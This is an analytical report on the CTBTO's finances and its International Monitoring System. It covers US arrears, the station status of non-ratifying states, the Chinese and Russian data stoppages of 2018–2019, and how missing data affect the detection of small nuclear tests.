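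This looks like a change from the year before. At the end of 2024, only 4.6% of members' dollar dues and 6.6% of their euro dues were unpaid. Even if the United States had owed all of that, it would have paid at least 79% of its dollar dues and 70% of its euro dues. If members had paid at the same rates in 2025, the Commission would have collected about 15 million more.

The Commission has some protection against a shortfall of this size because it has separate funds for capital investment and multi-year projects. It drew on them in 2025, when it spent about $158 million, more than its annual budget. But it needs that money for other purposes, including new equipment for many stations. The missing $22.3 million was almost as much as the $23.5 million it spent from its Capital Investment Fund that year. If the United States pays nothing for 2026, that alone will leave a gap of about $31 million.

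### The argument over US funding

DiNanno bases his case for changing US funding partly on the Commission's results. The Commission calls itself an interim body but has existed for almost three decades. In that time, Russia has modernised its nuclear forces, China has expanded its arsenal and North Korea has built one. DiNanno argues that the lack of detectable test explosions, for which Floyd credits the Commission, has not reduced the number of nuclear weapons and has done little for American security.

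In a speech that DiNanno quotes, Floyd counted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. He and DiNanno disagree about what the money is for. The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not limit the number of warheads, so growing arsenals do not show that it has failed in its purpose. But Floyd's comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1996.

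DiNanno also objects to what he calls "double billing". He writes that the Defense Department spends millions of dollars a year running the American stations in the network, while the State Department sends $29 million to the Commission in Vienna, some of which pays for stations elsewhere. He suggests that the United States should pay about 22% of the cost of its own stations and the Commission the rest.

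This is his most practical complaint. If the United States does pay for its stations separately, it contributes more to the network than its dues, and the Commission's lists of who has paid do not reflect that. But under his solution, either other members would pay more or the Commission would spend less on other stations. The second is more likely because the members have frozen the budget.

DiNanno wants the United States to attach conditions to its money too, with clear goals for the monitoring system. He also wants the Commission to hold other host states responsible for keeping their stations running, and Floyd to publicly criticise Russia and China. He thinks the prospect of losing $29 million a year gives the United States some influence over this, though he accepts that the sum is small by military standards, comparing it with the $700 million cost of a B-21 bomber. He proposes changing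 the terms of US support, not ending it.

DiNanno's legal argument is weaker. He says the United States has no obligations under the treaty because it has not ratified it and because the Bush administration publicly rejected any duty to uphold the treaty's purpose. But the United States owes its dues as a member of the Commission, whether or not it has that duty.

Supporters of the Commission argue mainly from the value of its data. In his October 2026 speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball calls the network a powerful way to monitor nuclear tests and warns that if the United States resumed testing, other states would probably test too. Someone who accepts both points has a strong reason to support paying for the network, because it can help show that other states are not testing, which weakens the case for the United States to test.

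The United States also gets much more than it pays for. If every signatory paid in full, other states would contribute about $109 million a year to a network whose data the United States can use, compared with its own $31 million. Critics can reply that the United States needs the Commission's data less than most members do because it has its own worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions. But other governments have little reason to trust American intelligence on its own, and they can check the Commission's data for themselves.

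The United States has accused China of testing a weapon in June 2020. Kimball says the data from the Commission's network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. He concludes that states need additional measures, especially inspections at short notice, though a critic could conclude instead that the network cannot answer the questions that most concern the United States. The United States first refused to fund the Commission's work on inspections in 2001, and Congress still excludes that work from US funding. American money could not make inspections possible before the treaty enters into force, but it would help the Commission prepare for them.

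The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Union called on all members that owe money to pay "without further delay", because the verification work and the Commission's financial health depend on it. The EU named no country. It also said it was worried about the frozen budget and that the stations must keep sending data at a high rate despite the freeze.

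Neither the EU nor the Commission can do much to make the United States pay. This weakens the practical case for paying, since the United States could probably save the money for several years and still benefit from the stations that others maintain. It would be taking a risk, though, because equipment would wear out faster than the Commission could replace it, and China, as the largest remaining contributor, would have a stronger claim to decide which repairs came first.

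## Which stations non-ratifying states host

The nine Annex 2 states that have not ratified the treaty are responsible for 95 of the 337 stations and laboratories in the planned network. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 80 of these. The United States and Russia, which have almost finished building, account for 70 of the 80. Half of China's facilities are certified, while Egypt and Pakistan have built none of theirs.

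### How the treaty assigns stations to states

The negotiators decided in 1996 where the stations would go. Annex 1 to the treaty's protocol lists each station's coordinates and its "State Responsible for Station". In the copy attached to Justice Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), the first entry is a seismic station at Paso Flores in Argentina.

A state can be responsible for a station outside its own territory. The treaty's protocol, posted online by the American scientists' group FAS, refers to states "hosting or otherwise taking responsibility for" facilities. The United States is responsible for several in Antarctica. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019) lists HA10, a hydroacoustic station on the British territory of Ascension Island, under the United Kingdom, but its *Station Profiles* lists it under the United States.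 The United States has 39 facilities with HA10 and 38 without it.

The list also includes stations in states that have not accepted the treaty. Two are in Pakistan, which has never signed and currently has no obligation to build either.

### From site survey to certification

The coordinates in the annex are only a starting point. According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, a survey team first checks whether the site is suitable and decides on the exact location and design. A contractor, usually chosen by international tender, then builds the station while the Secretariat reviews the work.

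The Commission counts a station as installed once its equipment is in place and testing can begin. It certifies the station once the station meets the technical specifications, sends data on time, and has equipment that digitally signs the data and enclosures with devices that detect tampering. The signatures and tamper detection give other governments some assurance that nobody has altered the recordings, which they need because the people running the station usually work for an institution in the host state.

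Building and certifying a station can take years even in a willing country. CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* describes IS10, an infrasound station in Manitoba. Canada's geological survey built it in 1998 and 1999, but the Secretariat did not make its certification visit until May 2001. Canada had paid for the construction under a scheme that let it deduct the cost from its dues in the year after certification, so a state that never had its station certified would not get its money back.

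The Commission has to revalidate a certified station if new equipment significantly changes what the station can detect or the quality of its data. It revalidated ten stations in 2025, including an American one on Guam. It also worked on 62 projects to replace ageing equipment, 14 of them in the United States, Russia or China. A state that has not ratified can therefore still have its stations renewed through the Commission.

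### Who owns and runs the stations

The hosts own the stations, and the local institutions that run them vary widely. The University of Alaska Fairbanks operates an American infrasound station in Antarctica. CTBTO's *HA11, Wake Island, United States Territory* names the US Air Force as the operator of a hydroacoustic station in the Pacific. A provincial disease-control office runs the radionuclide station in Lanzhou, China, and Russia's radionuclide laboratory belongs to its Ministry of Defence.

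The Commission uses post-certification contracts to support the operation of every type of station except auxiliary seismic ones. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), it had these contracts for 170 stations and noble gas systems in August 2025. The host is responsible for running and maintaining an auxiliary station, and the Commission's regular budget covers only authenticating its data and sending them to Vienna.

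Russia has 13 auxiliary stations and the United States has 12. The treaty itself assigns the running costs of those 12 stations to the United States as host, which partly answers Thomas DiNanno's complaint about double billing.

### The nine states compared

*Station Profiles* gives the status of every facility but is undated. With the one station that the Commission certified in 2025 added, its totals for every type of station match the Commission's count for 31 December 2025, so the table uses that date for all nine states.

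| State | Assigned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Not built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Iran | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Israel | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Egypt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
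| Total | 95 | 80 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

These figures include the four laboratories assigned to the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The Commission reports how many stations are in early contract talks but not which ones, so a few of the facilities in the last column may have been at that stage.

The United States and Russia, the two largest hosts, raise the group's overall certification rate. The other seven states in this group of nine have 10 of their 24 facilities certified, compared with about 95% for states outside the group.

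Failure to ratify explains only some of the gaps in the network. Of the 28 stations still uncertified at the end of 2025, 14 belonged to these nine states and four had no host. The other ten included stations assigned to Brazil, South Africa and the United Kingdom, which have all ratified.

### The American and Russian segments

Russia's segment of the monitoring network is complete. In March 2019 it still had four stations under construction, at Peleduy, Norilsk, Bilibino and Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk. The auxiliary seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk was the last to be certified, sometime after mid-2023.

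In July 2024 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Kondratenkov told a meeting of NPT members that Russia had recently finished "the largest certified segment to date" of the monitoring network, according to TASS's *Russia concludes that US not interested in ratifying nuclear test ban treaty*. Russia's segment was the largest in which every facility was certified, but the United States had more certified facilities. Russia revoked its ratification at about the same time as it completed its segment. Cooperation continued afterwards, and in 2025 the Commission held a training programme in Dubna for operators of Russian stations.

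Some of the stations in the United States existed before the monitoring network did. The United States installed PS46, a group of seismic sensors at Lajitas in Texas, in 1980 to monitor other countries' nuclear tests. The US government paid for several upgrades, and in 2001 the Secretariat added the communications link and data authentication that the network required.

By March 2019 the only American station still missing was IS54, an infrasound station at Palmer Station on the Antarctic Peninsula. CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* reports that a team of ten reached the site in a 24-metre sailing vessel and carried the equipment, including more than 700 kilograms of batteries, over rough ground by hand. They finished installing the station in February 2026, and it began sending data to Vienna. In April it was still awaiting certification.

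The United States finished this work about three months after voting against the UN resolution on the treaty. The Defense Department's threat reduction agency supported the project. Despite the vote and the unpaid dues, American agencies and scientists completed a station they had planned for decades.

The legal terms for the American stations are uncertain. According to CTBTO's account of HA11, the United States signed an arrangement in November 1999 covering its stations, and the arrangement entered into force in June 2004. The Commission's list of facility agreements does not include it. If the arrangement is still in force, the United States may have accepted more duties towards its stations than the list indicates.

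### China's slow build-up

Most of China's stations were running years before the Commission certified any of them. Ten were already operational in 2013, according to CTBTO. The Commission certified the first, the radionuclide station RN21 in Lanzhou, on 16 December 2016. RN21 had already detected radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in 2011. General Feng Danyu of the Central Military Commission said the certification showed "China's positive attitude toward the CTBT" (CTBTO, *First station certified in China*, 2016).

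Four more followed within a year. CTBTO's *2017*, an announcement of that year's certifications, gives these dates:

- RN22, a radionuclide station in Guangzhou, on 13 September
- PS12 and PS13, primary seismic stations in Hailar and Lanzhou, on 27 November
- RN20, a radionuclide station in Beijing, on 8 December

The two seismic stations each have nine sets of sensors and fill a gap in coverage of the region. Their data pass through China's national data centre in Beijing on the way to Vienna.

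After that the Commission certified no Chinese station for more than seven years. In 2025 it certified IS16, an infrasound station in Kunming that China had installed by 2013, about 12 years earlier. The available sources do not explain the delay, but the equipment was in place for most of that time, which suggests a political or administrative cause as much as a technical one.

Robert Floyd presented the certificate for IS16 during a visit to China in October 2025. On the same visit, he and a senior Chinese official attended a ceremony to start certifying AS22 and AS23, auxiliary seismic stations in Shanghai and Xi'an, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Sun Xiaobo Meets with Executive Secretary of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reports that Floyd also met defence and earthquake officials,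 and that a Foreign Ministry spokesman presented the progress as evidence that China fulfils its international obligations.

In August 2026, the CTBTO still listed both stations and the auxiliary stations at Baijiatuan and Kunming as installed but not certified. The infrasound station in Beijing was under construction, as it had been in March 2019, and the Beijing radionuclide laboratory was only planned.

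Some sources say China has 11 facilities and others say 12, depending on whether they count that laboratory. China has 11 monitoring stations, the number in Xinhua's *4 China-hosted nuclear activity monitoring stations certified by CTBTO* (2018), and the laboratory is the twelfth facility. Arms Control Association's *Five Chinese Test Detection Stations Certified* confuses the two counts by referring to 12 stations. It also says China is "treaty-bound" to certify them, which is not yet true.

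### Israel, Iran, Egypt and Pakistan

By March 2019, the Commission had certified all the facilities assigned to Israel: its auxiliary seismic stations at Eilat and Mount Meron, and its laboratory at the Soreq nuclear research centre. Israel's share was small and easier to complete than China's, but its case shows that a state can complete its whole segment without ratifying.

Iran has built only some of its monitoring stations. An Iranian earthquake research institute built the country's primary seismic station, PS21, near a village 45 kilometres north-west of Tehran, under a contract with the Secretariat. The Commission probably certified it in the early 2000s. Iran also has auxiliary seismic stations at Kerman and Shushtar that are installed but not certified. It has not built its infrasound and radionuclide stations, both planned for Tehran.

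Egypt's two seismic stations, at Luxor and Kottamya, never got beyond the planning stage. Both were listed as "planned" in 2019 and in the later station list.

Pakistan has not built its seismic station at Pari or its infrasound station at Rahimyar Khan either. It takes part in the Commission as an observer, and in May 2018 it hosted a team from Vienna for the Commission's first meeting in the country, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

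### India and North Korea

Neither India nor North Korea has any assigned stations. However, four places in the network have no named host: a primary seismic station, an auxiliary seismic station, an infrasound station and a radionuclide station. They were probably meant for India, because the protocol numbers stations alphabetically by country and all four fall where India would come. For example, AS38 is in Iceland and AS40 is in Indonesia, while AS39 is marked "to be determined".

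There is no similar gap for North Korea. The network has to monitor its test site entirely from other countries.

### Certified stations and working stations

Iran and China show that certification is a poor guide to a state's cooperation. During the first Trump administration, a news report said that the United States had let an American company export communications equipment for the Iranian stations. Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Bahram Qasemi, replied that the Commission had no active monitoring equipment in the country and received no data from it. According to Financial Tribune's *Iran's Nuclear Activities Not Being Monitored by CTBTO*, he explained that Iran had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Yet the Iranian station PS21 was already certified, so it must once have sent reliable data to Vienna.

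According to a statement republished by Scoop (2014), the Commission began receiving data from important Chinese stations on 1 January 2014. It did not certify any of them for almost three years. When it certified the Lanzhou station in December 2016, five others were regularly sending data without certification.

China had not ratified the treaty either, but it had stations supplying data in 2015, so Qasemi's explanation describes Iran's policy rather than a general rule for signatories. The Commission's count of certified stations that year left out those Chinese stations but included an Iranian station that, by Iran's later account, was supplying no data.

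## When host states send, stop and resume data

By the end of 2017 the Commission had certified five stations in China, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. All five stopped sending data to Vienna in 2018 and did not resume until August 2019. That same month, five stations in Russia, which had ratified the treaty, stopped sending data after a nuclear accident at a missile range. Outsiders suspected both governments of hiding something, but the Commission attributed the Chinese gap to contract talks, and Russian officials blamed their network.

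### Withholding and other causes of a gap

A host state withholds data when it decides not to send data that its station could send. Many gaps in the data have other causes. In CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), the Commission describes upgrading power supplies and electrical grounding and keeping better stocks of spare parts so that stations lose less data. Slow customs clearance of replacement parts can lengthen an outage.

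Several developing countries struggle to pay the running costs of their auxiliary seismic stations, and the European Union has funded repairs in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. If one of these stations stops sending data, a lack of money is a more likely cause than a government decision.

When a communications fault cuts the link to Vienna, the station may go on measuring. The operator can then send the stored recordings once the link works again, which is known as backfilling. A station that the Commission has not yet certified may send data only while the Secretariat is testing it, so a stop at the end of a test is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

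Many certified stations depend on fixed-price post-certification contracts, which also cover preventive maintenance. In 2019 the Commission spent $19.6 million on these contracts for 181 facilities (including noble gas systems and laboratories), an average of about $108,000 each. Operators report monthly, and the Secretariat checks their reports against each station's operation and maintenance plan. If a contract lapses, or the two sides never agree on one, an operator may lack the money or the authority to continue even if its government has no objection.

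| Cause of the gap | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Equipment failure | One station stops, a repair record exists, and the station has no recordings for the missing period |
| Communications fault | The station backfills its data, and other stations on the same link stop at the same time |
| Testing before certification | The station is uncertified, and the gap matches the end of a planned trial |
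| Missing or lapsed contract | The data stop and restart on dates that match the contract or the negotiations |
| Withholding | Working stations stop around a sensitive event or a political dispute, and the host gives vague or changing reasons |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Backfilling shows the detector was working during the gap, but a government that had ordered a pause could also release the stored data later. The stations' digital signatures guard against tampering but can't show why the data arrived late. The best evidence would be the station's logs and any instructions the operator received, but the host controls access to both, so outsiders usually have to judge from the pattern of the gap.

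### China before 2014

China had finished most of its 11 stations by the start of 2014, but none was connected to the International Data Centre until 2013, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). The main obstacle was settled policy rather than equipment. The Lanzhou station was already working in 2011, but China did not want to share all its potentially sensitive data before the treaty entered into force.

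The policy then changed quickly. Lassina Zerbo became head of the Secretariat in summer 2013 and visited China days later, in August. Chinese station managers received technical training in September, and data from key stations began to reach Vienna on 1 January 2014. If the remaining technical work took less than five months, China could presumably have done it much earlier.

Randy Bell, who directed the International Data Centre, called the data flow an important step towards certification and said it should also help China with scientific research and reducing the damage from disasters. Zerbo urged other countries with "unresolved issues" over their stations to follow China's example, but did not name them.

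### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

In April 2020 the Commission gave its account of the later Chinese gap to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. A spokeswoman said that all the certified stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after the Commission finished testing and certifying them. Talks on post-certification contracts with the Chinese operators ended in August 2019, and all five stations then resumed. She said there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

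The newspaper was asking because the United States had just accused China of blocking the data. The accusation came from the State Department's annual review of how other countries keep their arms control commitments, which it released in summary on 15 April 2020 and in full that June. In the full version, the department listed "frequently blocking the flow of data" among its reasons for doubting that China was observing a zero-yield test moratorium. Its other reasons were extensive digging at the Lop Nur test site, possible preparations to use the site all year round, and the use of chambers that can contain explosions.

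The State Department and the Commission agree on the main dates. The State Department also wrote that the data resumed in August 2019 after stopping for more than a year. They disagree about why the data stopped, but less than the word "blocking" suggests. The State Department conceded that there were "other, more plausible explanations" than concealment, and said only that it could not rule out activities at the test site that broke the moratorium. Rebecca Hersman, an arms control specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out in *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020) that most of the findings on Chinese testing were areas of concern, not determinations that China had broken a commitment.

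The State Department's public case has other weaknesses. The department wrote that China blocked data "frequently" but described only one interruption. It also said the Chinese stations were certified in 2018, although the Commission had certified them in 2016 and 2017.

The U.S. State Department's review from the previous year, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), alleged that China had probably carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018. The Chinese stations had stopped sending data that same year, but the public text on Chinese testing does not mention them. If American analysts believed that China had switched off its stations to hide those experiments, this was the obvious place to say so, although they may have done so in the classified version.

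The next review still contained a complaint about China's lack of transparency but did not repeat the accusation about station data (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*).

Concealment fits the evidence poorly, although it would explain why China wanted its stations to stop sending data. Switching off every certified station for more than a year was conspicuous, and stations in neighbouring countries could still record events in China. Concealment also doesn't explain why the data returned just as the contract talks ended.

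The Commission's explanation accounts for the start and end of the gap, but not for why the stations had to stop sending data during the talks. Chinese stations had sent data for years before certification, so they could clearly transmit without a post-certification contract.

Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, defends China by describing the interruptions as a normal part of certifying stations. This goes further than the Commission did. The spokeswoman he quotes said the data stopped after certification was complete, and a gap of more than a year is hardly a normal result of certification. China's embassy in Washington did not respond to the Wall Street Journal, and in the remarks Kimball quotes, a Foreign Ministry spokesman praised China's contribution to the Commission without explaining the gap.

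### When a contract dispute is also withholding

A government can stop sending data for a while without announcing a political decision, by letting its operators disagree with the Commission about money or working terms. Whether this happened in China depends on who was holding up the contracts and whether the government could have kept sending data in the meantime.

Several facts suggest that China could have kept the stations sending data. Different institutions run them, yet all the certified stations stopped in the same year and resumed together, which looks more like a decision by the central government than a series of separate disputes. The sums were also small. At the average price for 2019, contracts for five stations would cost about $540,000 a year, or roughly 2% of what China paid in dues in 2025. If the government had only wanted to keep its stations running, it could have covered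 that cost until the talks ended.

The delay may also have had administrative causes. China has no facility agreement with the Commission, so the contracts may have had to settle matters that such an agreement would normally cover, and several Chinese agencies may have had to approve them. A permit problem later caused a long delay at an auxiliary seismic station in Russia's far east. According to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station installed, sending data*, construction stopped in September 2021 over a permit connected with clearing forest. Work resumed in May 2023, after the two sides had negotiated for more than a year and amended the contract.

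But permit problems can only hold up construction, and the five Chinese stations were already built and had passed their tests. Most likely, the contract dispute was real and China chose not to send data from the stations until it was settled. That would be withholding, though probably to bargain over terms and not to hide a nuclear test.

The Commission's account also calls for some caution. The Secretariat depends on China's cooperation and had just got the data back, so it had good reason to describe the gap in neutral terms. It did not say publicly what the two sides had disagreed about. If the Commission had been slow to offer reasonable terms, it would be partly responsible for the gap.

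### Russia after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea, killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. Many analysts concluded it involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In October Thomas DiNanno, then a State Department official, said a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering such a missile from the seabed, according to a timeline by Krzyzaniak (2019) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

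Russia had seven working radionuclide stations in the network at the time. The two nearest the explosion, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the Commission contacted the stations immediately. A Commission spokeswoman told Reuters, in a report carried by The Fiji Times, that Russian officials had replied that they were having "communication and network issues".

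Three more stations stopped on 13 August. Early reports counted four silent stations in all, because the Commission had named only Bilibino and Zalesovo as additional stations. But on 20 August Zerbo announced that Peleduy had resumed along with Bilibino, so Peleduy must have been silent too, which brings the total to five. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) likewise reports that only two of the seven stations were sending data by 13 August and that two more had resumed by 20 August.

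Zerbo also published a computer simulation of where the wind would have carried radioactive material from the explosion. The table compares the dates the stations stopped sending data with the arrival times listed in the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

| Radionuclide station | Simulated arrival of the plume | Went silent | Status on 20 August |
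|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Silent |
| Kirov | 11 August | 10 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Silent |
| Peleduy | Not given | 13 August | Sending again |
| Bilibino | Outside the map | 13 August | Sending again |

Peleduy and Bilibino therefore sent no data for about a week. Zalesovo sent none for at least a week, and Dubna and Kirov sent none for at least ten days. Press reports from August and September 2019 give no date for when these last three resumed. On 20 August the Commission did not comment on the stations that were still not sending data, according to RFE/RL.

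The timing is the strongest evidence of withholding. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo all stopped on the day the plume was due or the day before. Bilibino fits this pattern less well because it is in the far north-east of Russia, well away from the simulated plume. It may have been shut down as a precaution or had a separate fault.

Chance is a poor explanation for so many failures. *Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019) summarises a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, showing that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. William Tobey, a former senior US nuclear security official, told the Associated Press that a power cut might disable one site but was a less likely explanation for several.

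The calculation does not rule out Russia's explanation, because a single network fault could stop several stations from sending data, and their failures would then not be independent. But such a fault would have to affect stations thousands of kilometres apart, one group three days after the other, and leave two other stations working. Russian officials gave no public details that would explain this.

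TASS reported that Peleduy and Bilibino were backfilling their missing data when they resumed sending, and that Zerbo thanked the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". The backfilling suggests that the detectors at those two stations had kept working, which fits either a communications fault or an order not to transmit.

Russia also had a motive to withhold data. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that the Defence Ministry, which runs the stations, had also conducted the missile test. The mixture of radioactive particles in the air could have helped foreign experts work out how the engine was built. In DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, suggested that Russia did not want others to have this information.

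Russia's own weather service did publish a list of four radioactive isotopes on 26 August. The list confirmed that nuclear fission had taken place, so Russia was not hiding everything. But Pollack thought it revealed little else, and a government could admit to a reactor accident while still wanting to protect the reactor's design.

The Russian government's public response makes a network failure harder to believe. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that data sharing was voluntary and argued that the Commission's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. Neither argument would have been necessary if the connection had simply broken. Russia probably withheld data from at least Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, although nobody has produced direct proof that it ordered the stations to stop sending.

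### Whether ratification made a difference

Russia had ratified the treaty in 2000 and had a facility agreement in force, so it was more strongly committed to the network than China was. But neither the ratification nor the agreement kept the data flowing when the Defence Ministry had something to hide. This shows that ratification does not guarantee that data will keep flowing while the treaty is not in force. It does not show that ratification has no effect, because this is only one case and Russia's gap was much shorter than China's.

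The Russian gap also concerned an accident that did not violate the treaty. It still suggests how a state might behave after a secret nuclear test, because that state would have even more reason to switch off its stations than one that had lost a missile engine.

A state's interests at the time seem to explain these interruptions better than its legal status does. China began sending data in 2014 without having ratified the treaty, stopped during a dispute and resumed when it had a contract. Russia stopped sending data while it was still a ratifier. When it revoked its ratification four years later, it said it would continue sending data.

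### Iran, and the claims of 2026

Iran's record is harder to classify. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman said the Commission received no data from the country because Iran had no active equipment and had not ratified the treaty. These reasons do not fit together well, since the first would mean the station could not transmit and might only have needed repair, while the second would mean Iran withheld data as a matter of policy. Iran may have been one of the countries Zerbo had in mind in 2014 when he mentioned unresolved issues. The spokesman's statement does not establish when the data stopped or whether the Secretariat had offered repairs.

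Claims about blocked Chinese data returned in 2026, when the United States accused China of testing a weapon in June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that DiNanno, who made the accusation, alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This method weakens the seismic signal and does not require anyone to switch off a station.

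Some commentators nevertheless connected the accusation of a secret test with the older charge that China had blocked monitoring data. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) noted that the State Department had complained of blocked data in June 2020, the month of the alleged test. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, wrote that China was "allegedly blocking data from its own seismic stations in 2020" and that the American evidence therefore probably came from US sensors.

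PISM has probably confused the date of the American review with the date of the gap. The review came out in 2020 but covered 2019, and both the State Department and the Commission said the data resumed in August 2019. The Commission gave its assurance about uninterrupted data in April 2020, so it does not cover the day of the alleged test. But the State Department did not repeat the charge in its next review, which covered 2020.

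### What the Secretariat can do about a gap

When data stop arriving, the Secretariat first asks the operator what happened, as it did with Dubna and Kirov. It can then give technical advice, send parts or staff, and ask for the missing recordings. In 2019 its staff made maintenance visits to only 11 certified facilities, because it relied mainly on operators and contractors for this work. The Commission says that where a host has no facility agreement, repairs can cost more and take much longer. This affects the United States and China in particular.

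These methods work when the host wants the station to run. If the host has decided to stop the data, the Secretariat can do little more than negotiate. It can offer a contract or send its head to meet ministers, as it did in China in 2013. It could presumably stop paying an operator that was not doing its job, but this would matter little to a large state and might prolong the stoppage. It cannot fine a host, and its staff need the host's cooperation to visit a station and find out why it stopped.

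The Commission can also publicise a gap in the data. Zerbo did this in August 2019, when he published the plume simulation while the Russian stations were not sending data and announced on Twitter when two of them resumed. Russia accused the Commission of meddling. The publicity may have led the two stations to resume sooner, but they might have done so that week anyway. Zerbo warmly thanked the operators, probably to make it easier for Russia to restore the other stations.

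In its routine reporting, the Commission publishes much less about gaps. It measures data availability, the share of the expected data that reaches Vienna, and listed "a high level of data availability" among its highlights for 2019, although China's certified stations were sending no data until August of that year. Those five stations are less than 2% of the certified network, so the network-wide figure can be high even when a major host sends nothing from any of its certified stations. In the same report, the Commission mentions "long running data availability problems" at four facilities but does not name them or give the cause.

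Member governments do not depend on these reports, because a competent national data centre will notice when a station stops sending data. The United States could have seen the Chinese data stop in 2018, but its public reviews of Chinese testing did not mention the gap until April 2020, eight months after the stations resumed sending.

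## What missing data and missing powers do to detection

A state cannot hide an ordinary nuclear test by switching off its own stations, because stations in other countries will still record it. Missing data matter much more when an explosion is small or deliberately muffled. Analysts may then need data from one or two more stations to locate the event and work out what caused it.

The American claim that China secretly tested a weapon on 22 June 2020 concerns an event of this kind. The public evidence comes from a single station in Kazakhstan. More seismic data might show whether the event was an explosion, but showing whether it was nuclear would probably require an on-site inspection.

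### Recording a test from another country

Seismic waves weaken as they travel, but most weapon tests have been large enough to register thousands of kilometres away. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Stations in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, 700 to 2,000 kilometres away, recorded China's tests well enough for researchers to build a catalogue from about 1,000 old seismograms (*Nuclear Explosions Records from Lop Nor Test Site Recorded by Central Asia*).

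Analysts can also locate large tests precisely. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004) located 19 Chinese underground tests using regional and distant records, including Chinese bulletins. For each of the 13 tests in vertical shafts, the calculated position was less than a kilometre from a matching feature in satellite images, according to the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory.

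### What nearby stations add

The Commission says its network can currently identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was about 30 times as powerful. This is a single figure for the whole world, but the real threshold varies with the number of stations nearby, the background noise and the rock between the explosion and the sensors.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, estimated the threshold around Lop Nur from the International Data Centre's bulletins. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so a complete list should contain more events at each lower magnitude. The centre's list for the region has more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025, but below about magnitude 4.0 it has fewer than expected, which means many real events smaller than that are missing.

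A nearby station helps because it receives the waves before they weaken much. This matters especially for high-frequency waves, which fade quickly and are the best evidence of very small events. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose recordings analysts add together to bring out a weak signal. In theory, an array of 16 sensors is four times as sensitive as one sensor.

Analysts can detect even smaller events if they have a recording of an earlier event from almost the same place. They use it as a template to search the data for the same wave pattern, even where it is barely stronger than the noise. According to Kitov, this lowers the detection threshold by about one unit of magnitude. Liang cites a more optimistic estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that templates from known test sites may reveal new explosions of a few tonnes or less. For recordings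 made within the region, the new event must be within several kilometres of the old one, so a state could make this method less effective by testing somewhere new.

No published estimate seems to compare the detection threshold at Lop Nur with and without the Chinese stations. The nearest equivalent comes from North Korea, where the ground at the test site still produces small tremors years after the last test. The International Data Centre found more than 20 between January and October 2021. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports that almost all the tremors in this zone are below magnitude 3, and that only two stations in the network can detect them, one in South Korea and one at Ussuriysk in Russia. If Russia withheld the Ussuriysk data, the network would still detect a large North Korean test, but analysts would have data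 from only one station for the smallest events.

An event is also hard to locate with only one station. An array can estimate the direction the waves came from, and the delay between different kinds of wave gives a rough distance, but small errors in either can shift the estimated location by tens of kilometres. Stations on different sides of the event reduce this error considerably.

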